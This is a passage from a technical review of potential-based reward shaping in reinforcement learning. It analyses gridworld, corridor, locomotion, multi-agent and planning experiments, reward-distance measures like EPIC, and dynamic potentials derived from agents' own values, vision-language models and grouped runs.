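These results all come from two 9×9 grids and one PPO configuration, with no bonus for varied behaviour. They also do not separate the effect of shaping from that of the map information it supplies. Giving the distance directly to the critic would help separate the two, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not run that comparison.

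### The same distance without the cancellation

Whatever the faults of potential-based shaping in these tasks, dropping the potential-based form was far worse. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 20 agents with a bonus of

max(0, Φ(s') − Φ(s)),

using the straight-line potential and the large view. Like the bicycle agent's reward, it charges nothing for going back. None of the 20 runs learned either task. Compared with proper shaping from the same potential, the area fell by 0.90 on SimpleCrossing and 0.45 on LavaCrossing, and both of these comparisons were among the registered ones.

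Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and pays up to 0.118 each time. Repeated forever, it is worth about

0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

in discounted reward, which is comparable to reaching the goal. The agents did better still. Their timeouts collected bonuses of 11.0 to 11.5, whereas the two-cell loop would yield at most 6.4 in 324 steps, so they had presumably found longer loops with fewer turns. They also rarely died in the lava (7.7% of early episodes), perhaps because dying would have ended their income.

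### Other distance rewards

In several other experiments, agents got stuck when their reward was based on straight-line distance to the goal, but most of these experiments did not use potential-based shaping, so they are weaker evidence about it. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) trained PPO agents to cross a maze while seeing only their own coordinates and the goal's. At the end of each episode, the agent received 1 if it had reached the goal and otherwise minus its distance from it. Reaching the goal is still the best outcome under this reward, but in all five runs the agent settled in a corridor at the top of the maze, close to the goal but cut off from it, and never reached it.

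Their reward resembles potential-based shaping. With no discounting, shaping with Φ = −d adds up over an episode to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which is a constant minus the final distance, as in the maze's failed episodes. But potential-based shaping would set the last potential to zero, a rule Grześ applies wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. All failed episodes from the same starting point would then have the same return, so stopping in the corridor would be no better than stopping elsewhere. The maze reward kept the best policy best but changed the ranking of the others, and the agent got stuck on one of those.

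Trott and colleagues also found that an agent can get stuck even without walls. Their agent moved around a 13×13 grid, switching pixels on or off to copy a picture, and its reward was minus the number of wrong pixels. It could have reached the goal without ever increasing that number. But an untrained agent that flips a pixel at random usually makes the picture worse, so PPO soon learned not to flip any and made no further progress. In a Minecraft building task, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes for the same reason. DQN, which keeps taking some random actions, gradually solved the pixel task, but only if it received the distance reward at every step.

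Their remedy runs episodes in pairs from the same start. Each agent is penalised less for its distance from the goal if it ends far from where the other ended, and the algorithm usually learns only from the episode that finished further from the goal. This discourages both agents from settling in the same dead end, and the method solved the maze in every run.

Measuring distance along the available route helps with other kinds of reward too. In *To the Max*, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024) trained agents to roll a ball through mazes. A reward based on shortest-path distance worked better overall than one based on straight-line distance, whose success depended heavily on the layout. They rewarded the agent for being in a cell instead of for a change in potential, so it could collect reward by staying put, and many agents did. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal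 Robots* (2026) replaced a straight-line reward with ten waypoints along the known route after the original reward made a simulated robot press against the nearest wall.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, used potential-based shaping in MiniGrid, with a distance that ignores obstacles. But they analysed only the tasks where the algorithm converged both with and without shaping. This suits a comparison of learning speeds, but it excludes any task where the algorithm converged only with shaping or only without it.

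## Which policy an agent has when training stops

Even if shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, a shaped agent may learn a different policy from an unshaped one, unless training always ends with the best policy or the course of training does not depend on the potential.

Some algorithms follow the same path with any potential. Suppose a program makes random changes to a policy, runs one episode with each version and keeps the version with the higher discounted return. If every episode starts in the same state and ends in a terminal state, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every return, so with the same random draws the program keeps the same versions whatever the potential. This also means shaping can't speed the program up. Shaping helps an agent only by changing the course of training, so wherever it is useful, the conclusion depends on the agent reaching the best policy.

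Many agents run out of training budget before they reach an optimal policy. If several policies are optimal, two agents can each learn one and still behave differently.

### A corridor with two goals

An agent starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −2 to 6, and it can step left or right. Both ends are terminal. Entering −2 earns 0.5, entering 6 earns 1, and all other steps earn nothing. With γ = 0.95, going left from 0 is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and going right is worth 0.95⁵ = 0.774. Right is also the better direction from every other position, even from −1, where going right is worth 0.735 and going left is worth 0.5.

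The table compares the shaped rewards and returns under two potentials. The left-goal potential is −0.1 times the distance to the left goal, and the right-goal potential is −0.1 times the distance to the right goal, except that both are set to zero at both ends of the corridor, as the terminal-state rule requires.

| | Left-goal potential | Right-goal potential |
|---|---|---|
| Step from 0 to −1 | 0.105 | −0.065 |
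| Step from 0 to 1 | −0.085 | 0.125 |
| Step into the left goal | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Step into the right goal | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Return from 0, going left | 0.675 | 1.075 |
| Return from 0, going right | 0.974 | 1.374 |

Going right is better by 0.299 in both columns, exactly as it is without shaping.

Suppose a Q-learner trains on each reward, with a table that starts at 0, ε = 0.1 and random choices between tied actions. With the left-goal potential, a single try of either action in any position from 0 to 4 makes left look better, because the step left raises its estimate and the step right lowers it. Once every position favours left, the agent steps right only when it explores, which is 5% of the time. It is then like a gambler who wins 5% of bets and has to get six ahead before falling two behind. The standard formula for this problem, known as gambler's ruin, gives the chance of reaching the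 right goal in an episode as

(19² − 1) / (19⁸ − 1) ≈ 0.000000021,

where 19 is 0.95/0.05. That is about 2 in every 100 million episodes.

The agent has a better chance of reaching the right goal early on, before it has tried the positions on the right. When it first enters position 1, it has about a 3% chance of randomly choosing right five times in a row and reaching the goal. Even this hardly helps, because one-step Q-learning credits the goal's reward only to position 5. Each earlier step to the right has lowered its own estimate, so positions 0 to 4 still favour left. The agent would have to return to position 5 to pass the credit back, and from then on it gets that far in about 4 of every 10 million episodes.

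With the right-goal potential, the agent usually learns immediately to go right. However, the step into the left goal earns 1.2, so an agent that reaches that goal early may favour left at position 0 for a while. At positions 1 to 5 it still favours right, so one exploratory step to the right usually takes it to the right goal. This happens in about 1 episode in 20, and repeated visits pass the goal's value back until the agent favours right at position 0 as well. It then reaches the right goal in 99.7% of episodes.

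An unshaped agent that starts at zero could also easily settle for the left goal, because it wanders at random until it first reaches a goal, and three times out of four that is the left one. The right-goal potential corrects this mistake, while the left-goal potential makes it almost certain.

Both agents would learn to go right given unlimited time. They would also do so in a reasonable time if their tables started at 2. That is above every optimal value in either shaped task, so they would try both directions before settling on one. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's navigation agents also ended training with a poor policy, although the reason is less clear than in the corridor.

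### Humanoids that run differently

Nobody knows the optimal policy for a running robot, so researchers can compare only the policies that training produces. Jeon and colleagues compared policies trained with three different rewards in a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The baseline mainly rewarded matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and penalised jerky or wasteful movement. The other two rewards added the aims of keeping the body upright and about 0.6 metres above the ground, and the legs straight and symmetrical. The "direct" version gave the robot a bonus at every step for how well it met these aims, while the potential-based version gave it the change in the same quantities.

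Jeon and colleagues trained ten times with each reward, using 4,096 simulated robots in parallel and 1,000 policy updates, which took about 30 minutes. They judged every policy by the baseline reward alone. All three versions reached similar performance. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher, but they call the gain marginal.

Its final scores also varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946 compared with 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline. This is weak evidence that it is more reliable. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two equally variable methods with ten runs each would have variances this far apart more than 20% of the time.

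The clearest advantage of potential-based shaping was that it was easier to tune. Jeon and colleagues added one aim at a time and varied its weight from a tenth of its normal value to ten times that. The potential-based version performed consistently across this range. With large direct bonuses, the robot pursued the bonus at the expense of running, especially when the bonus was for staying upright, since a running body leans and sways. The shaping theorem helps explain the difference, because a potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged even at ten times the weight, while a larger direct bonus changes the task. The theorem does not rule out slower learning with a large potential, but that was not a serious problem here.

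Robots trained on the baseline reward tended to run with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the robots learned this stance early in training, when they needed sideways stability to avoid falling, and then kept it. Both kinds of shaping corrected the stance, but they led to different body heights. The robots averaged 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the height that earned the largest bonus, and 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping.

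The heights differ because the direct bonus changes which policies are best. The difference in leg position between the baseline and the potential-based version is harder to explain, because those two rewards rank policies almost identically. The rankings can differ slightly because Jeon and colleagues did not discount their shaping term, but with their normal weights it adds at most 0.06 per step. The direct bonuses could add up to 11 per step, and matching the commanded speed and turning rate could add up to 15. An extra 0.06 could decide between two nearly equal gaits, but more likely, shaping helped the robots get past a stance that the baseline robots kept.

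The gain in speed was much larger in an earlier experiment. In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) trained a simulated human body with muscles to run. Their potential was higher when the body's knees and feet were closer to positions taken from a video of a human runner. After 12 hours of training, the shaped agent ran twice as fast as the unshaped one, and it was still clearly faster after 24 hours. They repeated each experiment five times.

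Malysheva and colleagues also compared potentials from three videos and several distance formulas. They stopped training the agents before performance levelled off, and they argue that all the agents would eventually perform equally well because shaping preserves the optimal policy. This inference fails in the corridor. Their algorithm, an actor-critic method with neural networks, is not guaranteed in general to reach the optimal policy, so the theorem does not establish where the learning curves would have ended.

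One experiment gives better evidence that a flawed potential need not hold an agent back. Researchers built a potential from the clumsy running of an unshaped agent that had trained for 12 hours. A new agent trained with this potential ran about as fast as the first agent after 12 hours, and more than twice as fast after 20. The new agent did not get stuck imitating the poor runner, though the potential gave it no head start either.

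A robot can learn very different gaits from the same reward. In *MPC-Injection*, Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026) trained a simulated two-legged walker with a reward that depended only on its speed. It learned to scoot along with its torso on the ground. They then trained it again with the same reward, but took 25% of its training data from a controller that plans its movements with a model of the robot's physics. In all five runs with each of two algorithms, the walker learned to walk upright, for a similar return. A four-legged robot likewise learned to trot instead of vibrating its legs. These comparisons did not use shaping, but shaping also changes the data an agent learns from. Where several very different gaits earn nearly the same return, their ranking by return gives little indication of which one the agent will learn.

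### Equivalent rewards with different results

In a more recent robot experiment, two rewards turn out to be nearly equivalent although they look quite different. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, trained a simulated four-legged robot without a hand-written reward. They had a language model compare recordings of the robot's movements, and trained a network on those comparisons to give each state a score σ(s). The robot's entire reward was the change in this score from one step to the next, which can be split into two parts:

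σ(s') − σ(s) = (1 − γ)σ(s') + [γσ(s') − σ(s)].

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping with the score as the potential, and the rest is the score multiplied by a positive constant. If the scoring network stayed fixed and the robot never fell, rewarding the change in score would therefore rank all policies in the same order as rewarding the score itself.

When Chen and colleagues rewarded the score instead of its change, the final policies performed worse. But when they rewarded changes in the learned rewards of other methods, training often stopped improving early or became unstable. The equivalence is only approximate here, because they kept retraining the scoring network and falls ended some episodes. The two rewards also differ in scale, which can itself affect learning.

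Planning problems allow a cleaner comparison, because the agent knows exactly what each action will do. Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, trained PPO agents on nine kinds of problem from a 2023 planning competition, such as stacking blocks and directing rovers. They kept the algorithm and network the same and compared nine ways of giving feedback. Three of these are closely related:

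- The terminal reward pays for the number of subgoals the agent has achieved when the episode ends.
- The progress reward pays for each change in the number of achieved subgoals.
- The heuristic version adds potential-based shaping to the terminal reward, using an estimate of the remaining cost as the potential.

With γ = 1, one of the two discount factors Shuhailo and colleagues tried, the progress reward adds up to the final number of achieved subgoals minus the initial number. It is then also a potential-based shaping of the terminal reward, with the number of achieved subgoals as the potential, so all three rewards rank policies in the same order. Shuhailo and colleagues instead treat the progress reward as a separate design and argue that its total depends on the agent's route.

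The table shows the percentage of problems that the agents solved, averaged over three training runs.

| Problems | Terminal reward | Progress reward | Heuristic shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 62.9 | 60.7 | 70.2 |
| Rovers | 56.4 | 52.0 | 60.7 |
| Ferry | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Average of all nine kinds | 40.4 | 39.5 | 41.6 |

Heuristic shaping had the highest average of all nine methods, but it beat the terminal reward by only 1.2 percentage points. It helped with blocks and rovers and may have hurt slightly with ferries. Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward had a limited effect in their setting. They also report that heuristic shaping often produced much longer plans. With γ = 1, the terminal reward doesn't favour short plans, and shaping cannot add that preference to the ranking of policies, so neither reward would encourage the agent to shorten a plan that already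 works.

### Choosing between equilibria

With several learning agents, shaping can change the outcome even if training continues until every policy has stopped changing. Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. A task can have several equilibria, and some may be better than others for every agent.

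In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that shaping doesn't change the set of equilibria, no matter how many of the agents receive it. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent task, so shaping doesn't change its best responses. They also extended Wiewiora's equivalence to several Q-learners, showing that a shaped learner affects the others in the same way as an unshaped learner whose Q-table starts at Φ.

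They tested how this affects learning in a two-agent game. The first agent starts by choosing between a safe option, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. If it chooses the risky option, both agents then pick one of two actions at the same time. The reward is 10 if their actions match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe option is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky option and matching on either action. Taking the risky option and failing to match is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better by choosing the safe option.

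Devlin and Kudenko ran ordinary Q-learners with ε-greedy exploration and γ = 1 for 100,000 episodes, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Their good potential gave a shaping reward of 5 for matching and −10 for failing to match, and their bad potential reversed these rewards.

| Reward | Where the agents settled |
|---|---|
| No shaping | On the best outcome 72% of the time |
| Good potential | On the best outcome 100% of the time |
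| Bad potential | On the safe option, never on the best outcome |
| Bonus that is not potential-based | On failing to match |

The bad potential encouraged the agents to fail to match, but failing to match is not an equilibrium with or without shaping, so they settled on the safe option instead. The agents in the last row did not have this protection. Devlin and Kudenko gave them a bonus of 30 for failing to match, with nothing to cancel it later, and the agents learned to fail to match.

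In practice, more training would not have helped the agents with the bad potential. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, sooner than the unshaped agents, which took about 29,000. Q-learning's guarantee of finding the optimal policy assumes that the environment behaves consistently, which is not the case when it contains other learners. In the corridor, a bad potential delays the best policy, perhaps for longer than anyone would wait, but in this task both agents already play the best reply to each other, so neither can do better by changing its policy alone.

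### Voting among unfinished policies

Differences between half-trained policies can also be useful. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that trains several learners on the same task with different potentials and lets them vote on each action. If the task had only one optimal policy and every learner had found it, they would all vote the same way and voting would make no difference.

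The experiment used Mountain Car, the task with the underpowered car. One potential rewarded the car for being further to the right, towards the goal, and another for being higher up. Each learner ranked the three possible actions, giving 2 points to the first, 1 to the second and 0 to the third, and the car took the action with the most points in total. The table shows the average number of steps the car needed during the first and last fifth of training, over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes. Tests stopped after 2,000 steps.

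| Learner | First fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 785 | 185 |
| Rightward potential | 379 | 290 |
| Height potential | 594 | 182 |
| Vote of the two shaped learners | 331 | 180 |

Whether the rightward potential helps therefore depends on when training stops. After a few episodes, the learner using it had a much better policy than the unshaped learner, but by the end of training its policy was much worse, probably because the car must first move away from the goal to build up speed. The vote performed about as well as the better of the two shaped learners at each stage, so the designer didn't have to know in advance which potential would work better when.

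All the learners processed the same stream of experience, from a car choosing its actions at random, so exploration cannot explain these differences. Only their rewards and step sizes differed. The rightward learner used half the step size of the others, which may account for some of its slow progress. According to the paper, shaping produced the early gains by spreading information about good states more quickly through the value estimates.

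A third potential, which rewarded speed, was better than the other two throughout. Its learner needed 150 steps in the last fifth of training, compared with 162 for a vote among all three. Voting is therefore a sensible precaution if the designer doesn't know which potential is best, but it can do slightly worse than the best potential alone.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

The difference between how a reward function ranks policies and which policy an agent learns from it also matters when researchers compare reward functions. They often learn a reward from human judgements or demonstrations, and may want to check how close it is to another reward without training an agent on each. Comparing the reward values directly would be misleading, because shaping can change every value without changing the task.

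*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, that removes the effect of shaping. It first converts each reward R into a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where the expectation is over randomly drawn states S and S' and a random action A. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the first two terms in the expectation contribute −γΦ(s') and Φ(s), which cancel it. What remains is γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S')], and this is zero if S and S' come from the same distribution.

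EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated rewards to 1 for exactly opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance 0.

Later measures are also invariant to shaping. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) addresses a different weakness of EPIC. Because EPIC draws states independently, it evaluates a learned reward on transitions unlike those the reward was trained on, where the reward may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) places EPIC in a general family of measures that convert rewards to a standard form, rescale them and then compare them. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls invariance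 to shaping "crucial" because rewards that differ only by shaping have the same optimal policies.

For the corridor, EPIC gives a distance of 0 between the rewards with the left-goal and right-goal potentials. This is correct as a comparison of tasks, since going right is better by the same margin under both rewards. But a Q-learner whose values start at zero will almost certainly settle on the left goal with one of these rewards and usually learn to go right with the other, so the distance doesn't predict the outcome of training here.

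There is still good reason to ignore shaping when the question is whether a learned reward ranks policies correctly, because shaping does not change that ranking. A measure that included shaping's effect on learning would have to specify an agent, because the effect depends on the algorithm, the starting estimates and the training budget. The two corridor rewards, for example, lead to different policies if the table starts at 0 and to the same policy if it starts at 2, so no single distance could be right for both agents. A measure based on numerical differences would do no better, because multiplying a potential by 1,000 would make the shaped reward look completely unlike the original even though both rank policies the same way.

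Shaping does matter to someone who plans to train an agent on the learned reward. Converting a reward to the standard form removes its shaping by adding a constant and a shaping term whose potential is the average reward for leaving each state, E[R(s, A, S')]. Comparing these averages for two rewards shows how differently they are shaped, but not how a particular agent will respond. To find that out, the designer has to train the agent on both rewards, with the intended starting estimates and training budget, and test the resulting policies on the original task.

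## Potentials that change during training

A designer who fixes a potential in advance has to know or guess which states are promising. Many methods instead build the potential during training and revise it as they learn more. According to Bahrpeyma, guidance changes over time because the agent's value estimates improve, novelty wears off, feedback shifts and predictive models get better. Such revisions can leave the optimal policies unchanged, but they disturb the estimates the agent learned under the old potential.

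### A timing rule that preserves invariance

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the invariance proof to potentials that change over time. Their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t' is the time at which it arrives in s'. The program adds a state's potential when the agent enters and subtracts the same number when it leaves, even if it has revised the potential in between. The later terms therefore still cancel, leaving only the potential that the state had on arrival, which the agent's next action can't affect.

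A program can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent enters a state whose potential is 2. If the program raises the potential to 4 and subtracts the new value when the agent leaves, 0.9 × (2 − 4) = −1.8 stays in the return. The agent could then learn to avoid states whose potentials tend to be raised.

Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent can converge even when its potential does not, contrary to what some researchers had believed. Their Q-learner ran in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new potential for that state at random between 0 and 50. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes, the agent still learned the shortest route, though more slowly than an agent without shaping. It also succeeded when the potentials ranged from 0 to the state's distance from the goal, which on average rewarded moving away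 from the goal.

These potentials never converged, but their averages stayed constant, at 25 in every state in the first case and half the distance to the goal in the second. The agent therefore had to learn despite noise around a fixed potential. The experiment doesn't show how an agent learns when the potential keeps drifting.

Two agents playing a version of the coordination game described earlier learned the best outcome less than 10% of the time without shaping. Both kinds of random potential made that outcome more common, and the agents still settled only on equilibria.

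### Why starting estimates can't reproduce a changing potential

Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial Q-values fails once the potential changes. Suppose actions a and b both lead from state s to s', but a gives a reward of 1 and b gives 0. Let γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, Φ(s) = 1 and Φ(s') = 2. The shaped agent's Q-value estimates start at 0, and the highest estimate in s' stays at 0 throughout. The agent tries a on its first visit to s. The program then raises Φ(s') to 4, and the agent tries b on its second visit.

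The first update moves a's estimate halfway towards 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 1.8. The second moves b's estimate halfway towards 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6.

| | Fixed potential | Revised potential | No shaping, table starts at Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for a | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Estimate for b | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Greedy choice | a | b | a |

The agent with the revised potential prefers the worse action because it tried that action after the revision. The mistake is temporary if the agent keeps exploring, but it changes which data the agent collects next.

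Devlin and Kudenko conclude that no starting table can capture such changes, because nobody knows them in advance. However, if Φ changes only between episodes, the shaped agent matches an unshaped one that adds each change in Φ(s) to all its estimates in s. In the example, the unshaped agent would add 2 to its estimates in s'. Its estimate for b would rise to 2.3, compared with 1.9 for a, which is the same gap of 0.4 as the shaped agent's.

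So even improving the potential can set back an agent that has already learned a lot. Suppose the true value of s' is 9 and the old potential is 2, so the correct shaped value is 9 − 2 = 7. Raising the potential to 4 brings it closer to the true value but lowers the correct shaped value to 5, so an agent that had learned 7 is now wrong by 2. A neural network faces the same problem, since each revision changes the function V − Φ that it has to fit.

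The designer could avoid the disturbance by subtracting the change in potential from the shaped estimates. But the agent would then learn exactly like an unshaped agent that started from the first potential, so changing the potential would have no effect. A new potential can guide a tabular learner only by making its old estimates wrong. Bahrpeyma considers it still unresolved how quickly a potential can change without destabilising the learner.

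### Using the agent's own values as the potential

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* needs no outside knowledge. Its potential is

Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over actions and η sets the strength of the shaping. The agent computes both potentials from its current estimates at every update, so its target becomes

r + γ(1 + η) max Q(s', b) − η max Q(s, a).

The paper proves that repeatedly replacing a whole table with these targets converges if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The Q-values converge to Q* − ηV*/(1 + η), which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The potential converges to ηV*/(1 + η), which is misprinted in the theorem as V*/(1 + η). With η = 2, the state values shrink to a third of their original size while the advantages stay the same, which may make the advantages easier to learn.

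At γ = 0.99, the upper limit on η is about 0.005, so the proof doesn't cover the paper's Atari experiments, which used values from 0.5 to 10. The limit is strict when each round replaces the whole table of estimates. For example, if two states lead only to each other and their estimates are wrong by +1 and −1, each round multiplies these errors by −[η + γ(1 + η)], so they grow when η is above the limit. An agent that moves its estimates only a small part of the way at each update can tolerate a much larger η.

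The table shows how the method compared with no shaping. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions.

| Environment | Learner | Result with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 grid | Full-table updates | About 20% fewer rounds with the best η |
| 40 Atari games | DQN | Over 10% better in 21 games, worse in 6 |
| Pendulum | TD3 | Better over a range of η |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | TD3 | Slightly better, possibly by chance |
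| Humanoid | TD3 | No significant improvement |

The grid result measures computation with a known model of the task, so it does not show how much experience an agent needs. The best η on the grid was about three times the proven limit.

The Atari agents trained for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of human level, and η of about 2 worked best overall. The counts of better and worse games are less reliable, because for each game the paper reports whichever of six nonzero values of η scored best. Picking the best of six noisy results would favour shaping even if it had no effect. Even so, shaping did worse in six games. The paper suggests setting η to 0 in those games, but a designer would have to train with and without shaping to identify them.

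These experiments also don't separate the effect of shaping from that of a change in step size. For an agent that learns only state values, the paper proves that the method is equivalent to multiplying the step size by 1 + η and dividing the rewards by 1 + η. With Q-values, an additional term widens the gaps between action values. The Atari runs used the same step size for every η, so some of the gain may have come from faster updates. An unshaped agent with a retuned step size would be a fairer comparison.

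The paper's hypothesis was that the older copy of the network that DQN uses in its targets would provide a steadier potential, but shaping helped only when the potential came from the current network. The two-state example suggests a reason. If the targets depend only on the old copy, refreshing that copy resembles replacing a whole table, which is unstable for large η.

### A flaw in dynamic potential-based advice

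Sometimes guidance takes the form of a direct reward for certain actions, such as +1 for moving right or down in a grid. A method called dynamic potential-based advice tries to make such rewards safe by learning a potential Φ(s, a) from them. It treats the negative of the advice as a reward and learns its value function, so that eventually, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s', a').

Rearranging gives γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) = advice. Once the potential has settled, the agent therefore receives the advice itself as extra reward and has no protection against bad advice.

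The invariance proof does not guarantee that this method preserves the optimal policy, because its potential depends on the action. Shaping lowers each Q-value by Φ(s, a), which can change the order of the actions unless the agent adds Φ(s, a) back before choosing. The method sets the initial potential to zero and makes no correction, on the assumption that the agent only has to add back the initial potential. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the agent has to add back the current potential.

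They tested this on a 2×2 grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that gave 1 for moving away from it. An agent next to the goal that steps away and back forever gets a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 1.10, which is more than the 1 it would get for entering the goal. Agents using the original method never converged to the optimal policy, even with extra exploration, but agents that added back the current potential did.

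With the correction, however, agents given good advice learned more slowly than unshaped agents on the same grid. To see why, suppose the agent takes an advised action for the first time, with all estimates at 0 and a step size of 0.1 for the potential. The action's potential falls to −0.1, but the shaping reward uses the old potential and is still 0. When the agent adds the new potential to the action's Q-value, the action it should repeat scores −0.1, below the untried actions, which still score 0.

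Behboudian and colleagues propose an alternative called policy invariant explicit shaping, which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the original reward and Φ from the advice, then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes, after which the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner. This is not potential-based shaping. The method preserves the optimal policy because the advice never enters the Q-values and eventually disappears.

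On the 2×2 grid, the new method found the optimal policy with both good and bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than unshaped Sarsa on a 20×20 grid and in Cart Pole. These tests compare complete methods, each with its best settings, and the new method had more settings to tune. In particular, Behboudian and colleagues removed the advice over 5 episodes when it was bad and 50 when it was good, which a designer can't do without knowing in advance how good the advice is.

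### Potentials from a vision-language model

A vision-language model can judge progress from camera images, so the designer doesn't have to write a potential by hand. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) gave such a model a description of a robot's goal and had it pick which image in each pair was closer to that goal. They trained a network to give higher scores to the preferred images, then scaled the scores to between 0 and 0.9 to get a potential. As the robot reached new states, they collected more comparisons and retrained the network.

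The robot learned from a stored collection of past steps. After each revision of the potential, the program recomputed all the stored shaping rewards to match. This departs from the 2012 timing rule, but between revisions the data are the same as under one fixed potential, so the original theorem applies. Immediately after a revision, however, the value network's estimates are still fitted to the old potential.

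Müller and Kudenko tested seven simulated tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, with five runs each. The robot received a reward of 1 for each step on which the object was in its goal position. Shaping improved on this sparse reward in every task, though only slightly for opening a door or a drawer, where the model's choices were no better than chance. In the other five tasks, its choices were right 55% to 75% of the time. Adding the learned scores directly to the reward worked about as well as shaping in two of these five tasks and worse in the other three.

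In a further experiment, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a simulated judge of known accuracy and trained 20 robots per setting to open the door. Better judgements clearly improved learning once accuracy reached 60%. But robots with a judge that was always wrong also started worse than robots trained without shaping and finished ahead of them.

Outperforming the sparse reward therefore does not show that a potential contains useful information. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even wrong potentials led to more efficient exploration. This is plausible, because a positive potential makes untried actions look better when a network's estimates start near zero. A comparison with a constant potential would help test this. The differences between accuracy levels are better evidence that the judgements themselves help, since only the labels changed.

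### Potentials from groups of agent runs

Language-model agents often receive a single reward at the end of a long task, so they learn little about which steps helped. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used a proof checker to reward individual steps. They interpret this as approximate shaping, with the probability that a partial proof can be completed as the potential. The exact guarantee does not apply to an approximation. In most settings, the step rewards did better than rewarding only the finished proof.

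*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates a potential from several runs of the same task. It groups the moments at which the agents saw the same text, and the potential of that text is the average return that followed. For example, two agents in a simulated house stand in front of a closed cabinet where they have to put a mug. One opens it, the other repeats a useless command, and both later fail. Methods that assign credit to each step based on how its run ended give both actions the same credit. If the average return is 0.4 with the cabinet closed and 0.6 with it open, opening it raises the potential by 0.2, while the useless command leaves it unchanged.

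Zheng and colleagues add these differences to the advantage estimates instead of the reward, after rescaling them among the actions taken from the same state. The differences get less weight on tasks where most runs succeed. They state that their method lacks the invariance of potential-based shaping, since the rescaled terms no longer cancel along a path. If the potentials were exact values, the differences would on average equal the advantages, but with few runs the potentials can be quite inaccurate.

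The tests on household tasks isolate the effect of the potential term well, because the model and the rest of the training stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed.

| Training signal | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Step-level comparison of returns | 89.7 | 83.7 |
| With potential differences at full weight | 87.6 | 84.6 |
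| With potential differences at reduced weight on easy tasks | 93.0 | 88.7 |

The potential clearly helped only with the adjusted weight. At full weight, it lowered the success rate on familiar tasks. Zheng and colleagues evaluated each trained model three times, which does not show how much the results would vary between training runs. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, their method did best on familiar tasks, but an earlier method without the potential did better on new ones (92.2% versus 90.8%).

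## Learning bounds that shaping barely changes

Designers add shaping hoping that the agent will need less experience, but Bahrpeyma points out that policy invariance shows only that shaping is safe, not that it helps. Learning theory measures the experience an algorithm needs mainly by sample complexity, which is the amount of experience it takes to reach a policy of a given quality, and regret, which is the total reward the agent loses while learning, compared with acting optimally throughout. Two theorems bound these quantities using a property of the task. Shaping leaves that property unchanged for ε-greedy agents with tables and changes it by at most a factor of two for an algorithm called UCRL2.

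### How far ε-greedy exploration reaches

An ε-greedy agent explores only in the neighbourhood of its current greedy policy. It soon discovers an improvement that takes one unusual action, but it hardly ever takes ten particular unusual actions in a row. Dann and colleagues express this as a number, the myopic exploration gap. Let g be the agent's greedy policy. With a table, the gap is the largest value of

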